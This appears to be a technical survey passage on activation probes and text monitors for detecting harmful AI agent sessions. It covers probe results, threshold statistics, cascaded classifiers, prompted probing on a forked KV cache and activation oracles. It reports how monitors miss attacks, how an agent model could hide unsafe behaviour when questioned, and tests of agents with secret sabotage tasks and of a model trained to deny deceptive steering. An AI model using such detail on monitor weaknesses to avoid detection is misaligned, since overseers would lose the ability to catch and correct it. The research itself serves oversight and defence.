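| Anthropic (January 2026) | Linear | Rolling mean or moving average | A turn |
| Google (January 2026) | Small neural network | Attention in windows, then the maximum | A whole transcript |
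| OpenAI (November 2026) | Small neural network | Attention pooling with decay | A turn |
| Iris (November 2026) | Small neural network | Recurrent memory | A chunk |

With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the best of three text monitors, the language model Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The two caught similar shares of harmful sessions, 94.1% and 92.6%, so the probe's advantage is mainly that it finds more of the harmful parts within sessions.

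However, the probe was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, while the text monitors were general-purpose models given the policy in a prompt and one attempt per chunk. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%). With a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

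For comparison, a probe without memory, which scores each token separately, detected 83.3% of harmful chunks and 92.7% of harmful sessions, so the memory, too, helps mainly with locating the harm. In one session from real use, this probe missed four later harmful steps that the Iris probe caught, though Alfano and colleagues chose the session to illustrate the difference. A memory could help with steps that look innocent without the earlier request, but the comparison doesn't show that it can connect two innocent remarks, as the server session requires. A probe with full attention over the transcript could in principle compare any two tokens, but it did slightly worse than the Iris probe at ranking chunks and needed far more computation.

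#### Requests, actions and timing

The Iris probe detected harmful requests more reliably than it detected the model's harmful assistance. At the stricter threshold, it caught 71.4% of harmful requests and 62.3% of harmful assistance. At the looser threshold, the rates were closer, at 94.7% and 92.4%.

For stopping harm, the time of the first alarm matters as much as whether there is one. At the looser threshold, the results for the 2,828 harmful test sessions were:

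| First alarm | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The early alarms may be responses to harm that had already begun rather than predictions. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.80% in harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these chunks and found that many seemed harmful, so the labels may mark the start of the harm too late. The memory may also keep the score high after a harmful passage, which would explain false alarms later in a session but not the early ones.

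A separate test used recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attempts to make Beam misbehave, 1,282 succeeded. The probe flagged 1,171 of these before the answer began and another 24 during the answer, so reading the answer added little in these cases. Blocking the flagged attacks would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Shade never received feedback from the probe, and an attacker who did might find ways around it. Even without feedback, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of misbehaviour tested.

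#### Chunk labels against session labels

To isolate the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in whether the labels covered chunks or whole sessions. They compared them with a partial AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still guessing and 1 is perfect. With a typical training setting, the results were:

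| Training labels | Requests | Assistance | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| Session | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |

Two other settings gave the same pattern. A probe trained on session labels can succeed by giving a high score anywhere in a harmful session, and its labels don't mark the surrounding chunks as harmless. Such a probe is good enough for deciding which sessions to review later, but a monitor that interrupts the agent, or lets it continue once it has refused, needs a probe trained on chunk labels. The result also matters for research on when models compute something, because the position where a probe fires depends partly on its labels. A probe trained on session labels is therefore poor evidence of where the danger first appears in the activations.

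#### Long sessions and unfamiliar data

Detection got worse for both probes and text monitors as more text preceded a chunk, though the Iris probe kept the highest estimated score at every length. Only 29 test sessions had a chunk with more than 128,000 tokens before it. Late chunks differ in content from early ones, so length may not be the whole cause.

Text monitors did better in two other tests. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some with about a million tokens, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% at the looser threshold and the text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%. The text monitors judged whole sessions, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token. On requests with no preceding session, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 2.9% for Kimi K3. When Alfano and colleagues compared all monitors at low false-positive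 rates, the three text monitors did best.

The training data matter at least as much as the design. A version of the probe trained only on sessions from the automated attacker scored 0.937 (by the same partial AUROC) on new sessions from that attacker, but 0.698 on sessions from real use and outside suppliers. When a training set of about the same size also included sessions from these other sources, the score on them rose to 0.836, while the score on the attacker's sessions fell only to 0.930.

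### Setting the threshold

A developer with a good probe still has to choose a threshold and show that it will keep false alarms rare. The simplest choice is just above the highest score in a set of m harmless sessions. If those sessions are independent and resemble future ones, the chance that the true session false-positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance below δ, the developer needs

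m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Gao calculates that m is 59 for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5%. For a rate of 1% it is 299, and for 0.05% it is 5,990. These are the minimums for setting a valid threshold, and meeting them doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch anything. The sessions must also be independent, so ten runs of the same task don't count as ten, and the 19,000 tokens of one session count as only one. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that operate websites, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold.

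Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool results. Gao ran each case ten times with Qwen2.5-7B and used a probe to predict in which runs the model would obey the planted text. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%. The test had two fewer harmful cases than Gao had required in advance, and counting ten runs as one case is stricter than ordinary use.

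A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases must fall within the scores of that 8%, above every harmful case. If the probe scores a few kinds of harmless session too high, it can therefore become useless at low false-positive rates without its AUROC falling much.

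A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change with the traffic. At the threshold meant for 5%, the Iris probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the automated attacker, 6.9% of those from real use and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, though the last figure is very uncertain. Developers should therefore measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on each new kind of agent before letting the monitor interrupt anyone.

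### A cheap probe with a careful second stage

The developer can relax the threshold if an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of trial operation on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system used about one fortieth of the compute needed to run a Haiku-sized classifier on everything. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against the more compute-intensive system, but these counts are too small to tell which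 system is safer.

The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier tend to miss different attacks. This is part of the reason that combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. Their system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, and that they worked well as a first stage. OpenAI uses more layers to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*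 (2026) lists activation probes first, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a response by people.

The second stage receives only what the first one passes on, so it can't catch a harmful session that the probe has scored as safe. This affects what the first probe should look for in the server session. If the model never connects the request with the remark about ownership, a probe trained to find the danger may score the session as safe, and it won't reach the second stage. A probe for a broader target, such as any action that can't be undone, could flag "now clear the server" without that connection. A text monitor could then read the whole transcript and find out who owns the server.

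The drawback is that the text monitor has to review many ordinary deletions, processing thousands of tokens each time. It can connect a deletion to third-party harm because it is instructed to look for such harm, which the user's request did not mention. A developer could also ask the monitored model itself about third-party harm, since it has already processed the transcript.

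## Supplying the question: making the model compute what the monitor needs

In prompted probing, the monitor adds its own question, here about harm to other companies, and a probe reads the resulting activations. The developer then doesn't have to rely on the model having already connected "now clear the server" with the remark about ownership.

### Asking on a copy of the cache

The question must not stay in the conversation, or the model would respond to it. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, describe a way to remove it, which they call a KV-cache fork:

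1. The software notes where the transcript ends in the KV cache.
2. It runs the question's tokens through the model as if they came next. They can attend to the whole transcript through the cache.
3. A probe reads the activation at the question's last token.
4. The software deletes the question's keys and values, and the conversation continues from the noted position.

Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, the question can't change any activation in the transcript or the model's reply.

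Suppose a transcript has 20,000 tokens in 100 messages of equal length, and the question has 40 tokens. Reading the transcript requires about 200 million comparisons between pairs of positions in each attention head. The extra work depends on how often the monitor asks:

| The monitor asks | Extra tokens | Extra tokens relative to the transcript | Extra attention comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 40 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
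| After every message | 4,000 | 20% | 20% |
| At every token | 800,000 | 40 times | 40 times |

For comparison, a text monitor would process 20,040 tokens to answer the question once, though the monitor could be a smaller model. Prompted probing therefore takes very little compute at a few chosen moments, but far too much if run at every token.

Further questions add little computation, because they can all use the same cache. *BoRP* (2026), a system that rates chat sessions against several criteria, processes the shared dialogue once and then each question separately. For a dialogue of L tokens and N questions of q tokens each, the total is L + N × q tokens. Ten 40-token questions about the example transcript would require processing 20,400 tokens, or 400 if the live cache is still in memory.

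The delay is also short because the model can process the question's tokens in parallel. With Llama-3.1-8B, David and colleagues measured a delay of less than 4 milliseconds when adding 30 tokens to a single request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Their prompts had at most 1,531 tokens, so the delay would be longer for a long agent session. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses learned vectors instead of a worded question. It runs the vectors through the small draft model that some systems use to guess upcoming tokens, then discards the vectors.

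David and colleagues developed the fork to deal with typos, and the text they added contained no specific question. A typo sharply changes the activation at its own token, but the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, a probe at the end of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without typos, but only 85.4% when each message had about three. With the added text, a retrained probe caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% of those with them. Some of the benefit of an appended question may therefore come from moving the probe away from the user's last words, so a fair test has to compare the question with other text of the same length.

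### Tillman and Mossing's comparison

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested prompted probing at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. In the main set-up, a yes-or-no question followed the passage, and a linear probe read the last token before the model's answer, three quarters of the way up the layers. They first rewrote each conversation as plain text and ran the model on it again, so they tested the effect of the question but not the reuse of a live cache.

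They compared this with three alternatives. One was an ordinary probe on the passage's last token. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation using a few active entries out of a large set (here about 64 of 512,000), and trained a probe on the highest value of each entry across the passage. The last simply asked the model and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The paper plots AUROC against the number of positive training examples without listing the values, but the ranking is clear:

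| Method | Few labelled examples | Many labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted probe | Generally the best probe | About level with the autoencoder probe |
| Ordinary probe | Well behind the prompted probe | Closer to the prompted probe |
| Autoencoder probe | Usually behind the prompted probe, and weak on film reviews | About level with the prompted probe |
| Asking the model | Strong, and needs no examples | Probes can overtake it, by a wide margin on wrong answers |

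Prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary ones when both were trained on English text and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on other text. Combining the prompted probe with the yes-or-no output brought no real gain over using whichever of the two was better.

Putting the question before the passage as well as after it helped only slightly, so the model can apparently do most of the necessary computation after reading. This suits live monitoring, because the model would have to reprocess the transcript for each question placed at the front. Ten such questions about the 20,000-token transcript would require processing more than 200,000 tokens.

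The tasks are easier than the server example in that each concerns a single passage. With enough training data, the autoencoder probe did about as well without a question, so much of the information was probably already in the passage's activations. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather that information at the last token. Their experiment provides less evidence about judgements the model hasn't yet formed. The box experiments provide better evidence about those, since a box's contents became decodable only after the text included a question about that box.

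### Later tests

*Prompted to Discriminate* extends the comparison to three open models and 13 benchmarks, using the cache fork. Each test used a benchmark that the probe hadn't seen in training. To find out which part of a question helps, the researchers compared additions of similar length. One told the model to read the message carefully, another to classify it as A or B without saying what the letters meant, and another to classify it as malicious or benign. The table shows the change from having no addition, with attacks counted at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts:

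| Addition | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | Attacks caught, Llama | Attacks caught, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.004 | +0.006 | −9 points | +17 points |
| Classify as A or B | +0.036 | +0.027 | −8 points | +18 points |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.032 | +20 points | +24 points |

The meaningless classification improved AUROC almost as much as the real one, so most of that gain comes from asking the model to classify at all. Naming the classes matters more at the strict threshold, where it raised Llama's average detection rate from 31% to 51%. Qwen, whose probes already scored close to the maximum, gained little from any addition. All the benchmarks are single chat messages. A question about A and B would help little with the server, because it does not prompt the model to look up who owns the server.

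In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked agents a question after every tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in separate copies of the transcript. Their probes, trained on 152,980 mostly artificial transcripts, detect statements that the model believes to be false. Subtracting one answer's probe score from the other's shows which answer the model treats as the lie, and cancels out anything in the transcript that affects both scores equally.

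In SHADE-Arena, where some agents have secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. On SHADE-Arena and a similar benchmark, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. However, the text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the agent had its instructions. The result shows that a question can bring out information an agent has about its own conduct, but not that it would help an agent detect a danger it had missed.

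### Bringing the question to stored activations

The monitor could instead give the question to a second model, along with activations saved from the first. Anthropic describes one such model, an activation oracle, as a language model, usually a copy of the target model, with extra training in answering questions about activations. At an early layer of the oracle, the software adds the saved activations at placeholder tokens in the prompt, and the oracle answers in words. In one test, the target gives hints about a secret word it has learned never to reveal, and the oracle has to name the word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four such auditing tasks.

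Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without any question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model, V, to write a description of an activation h, and another, R, to rebuild h from that description alone. Training reduces the error

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The versions they evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had assumed the user was a Russian speaker well before it replied. This clue led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They point out that nobody would have known to ask about this.

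The methods differ in which model does the computing and what it can draw on:

| Method | Who receives the question | What that model can draw on | Who may form a new judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted probing | The target | The whole transcript, through the cache | The target |
| Activation oracle | A second model | The activations it receives | The second model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nobody | One activation | The model writing the description |

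A decoder's answer depends only on the activations it receives, the question, and what it learned in training. Suppose the third message's activations encode that another company owns the server, but nothing about harm. An oracle given these activations and the question "Would it be safe to wipe this machine?" might well answer no, but it would have inferred this from the ownership, as any capable model could from the message itself. It also couldn't tell what the user will later ask for. To connect that request to the third message, the oracle would need activations that encode both, and it would have to make the connection itself if the target model hadn't.

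Anthropic gives another example of the same concern. A model may represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to guess nationality could infer it from those facts itself.

### Difficulties with activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that the oracles often guess wrong and are poorly calibrated. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 49.4% of the oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were too generic to be useful, and others were confidently wrong. For example, when asked about a puzzle on ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was unsure how many fish were in a pond.

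Another problem is that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. To test for this, the researchers gave the target either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, and took activations from identical words in its reasoning. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. On topics that are politically sensitive in China, it revealed censored information roughly as readily without activations as with them, because it had already learned the facts.

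Some of these problems come from how people use and test the oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that one oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question. Its answers had an accuracy of 0.50 at detecting sycophancy, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The earlier study found an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on its own sycophancy test. This bias would explain that result only if the researchers had calculated the AUROC from plain yes-or-no answers.

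Better training data reduced vagueness and hallucination but didn't eliminate them. Repeated sampling also helps. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, while answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on were right 94.3% of the time. Only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement, so requiring it suits an investigation better than a monitor that must always give a verdict. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the oracle reporting it, so a missing answer isn't evidence of safety.

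Autoencoders also invent details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that points recurring across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of the 20,000-token transcript would take ten million tokens, over twelve times as many as asking the 40-token question at every position.

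### Objections and replies

A judgement that appears after a question is poor evidence of what the model was considering before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about models that recognise a test. A follow-up question lets the model combine clues it hadn't combined while it was replying. This is a good reason to use activations from the original run when investigating whether an agent knowingly deleted someone's data. But to prevent the deletion, the monitor needs the inference that the question prompts.

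The wording of the question can also affect the result. In the agent tests, the choice of question changed AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more. Probes that compare activations under two kinds of prompt are even more sensitive to wording. Noël found that the directions from such comparisons had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when built from different examples with the same wording, but only 0.37 when the wording changed. Adding more examples with the same wording would therefore not solve the problem. A developer can choose one question, use it to train the probe and set the threshold, and then check the result with several other wordings. This makes the monitor usable on one model, but its scores still can't be compared directly with those from another model or question.

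Someone has to know what to ask and when. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe detected the denials almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997) when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. When the prompt described a non-paying customer, the model behaved normally and the probe detected only 2% of its denials. A question about one danger also won't reliably reveal another. Asking broad questions and asking several at once reduce the risk of missing a danger and add little overhead. Developers can also use autoencoders on a sample of sessions to find out what else to ask.

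Tillman and Mossing also warn that a monitoring question could signal the model to hide unsafe behaviour, since the monitor and the agent are the same model. A probe offers some protection because it doesn't rely on the model's answer. In both agent benchmarks, the best probes caught more sabotage than the model's own answers did when only 1% of harmless steps could be flagged. But in the tests on hidden goals, the two did about equally well (median AUROC 0.908 and 0.913). It makes sense to keep an ordinary probe running alongside the question, since it works without a question and so can't give the model that signal.

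Each question also uses some compute, but the monitor can limit this by running questions only when a probe that uses less compute flags suspicious activity or when the agent is about to take an irreversible action.

### Asking about the server

In the server session, the monitor should add its question after "now clear the server", when the model has processed both the remark about ownership and the request. The question, added to a copy of the cache, could be: "Would carrying out the latest request destroy data belonging to anyone other than the user's firm? Answer yes or no." The probe reads the last token before the answer. If the score is too high, the software holds the command and prompts the user to confirm who owns the server. The monitor can repeat the question before each later command that deletes or overwrites files. Ten such checks would add about 400 tokens, or 2% of a 20,000-token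 session.

Asking at the third message would be less useful, because it wouldn't yet be clear which of the session's many facts might matter later. The wording also matters. The question from the agent tests, about doing anything the user hadn't asked for, wouldn't reveal the danger, because the user did ask for the deletion and the agent could truthfully answer no.

To train the probe, a developer could use pairs of sessions with the same request, in which either the user's firm or another company owns the server. Testing it with and without the question, on new sessions, would show whether the question helps:

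| Without the question | With the question | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model had already connected the facts |
| Fails | Works | The model connects them when asked |
| Fails | Fails | The model can't connect them in one pass, or has lost track of who owns the server |

In the last case, the monitor could let the model write a few sentences of reasoning on the copy before the probe reads it. Two hundred tokens of reasoning would still be only 1% of the session, but the model would have to write them one at a time, so the agent would wait longer before acting.
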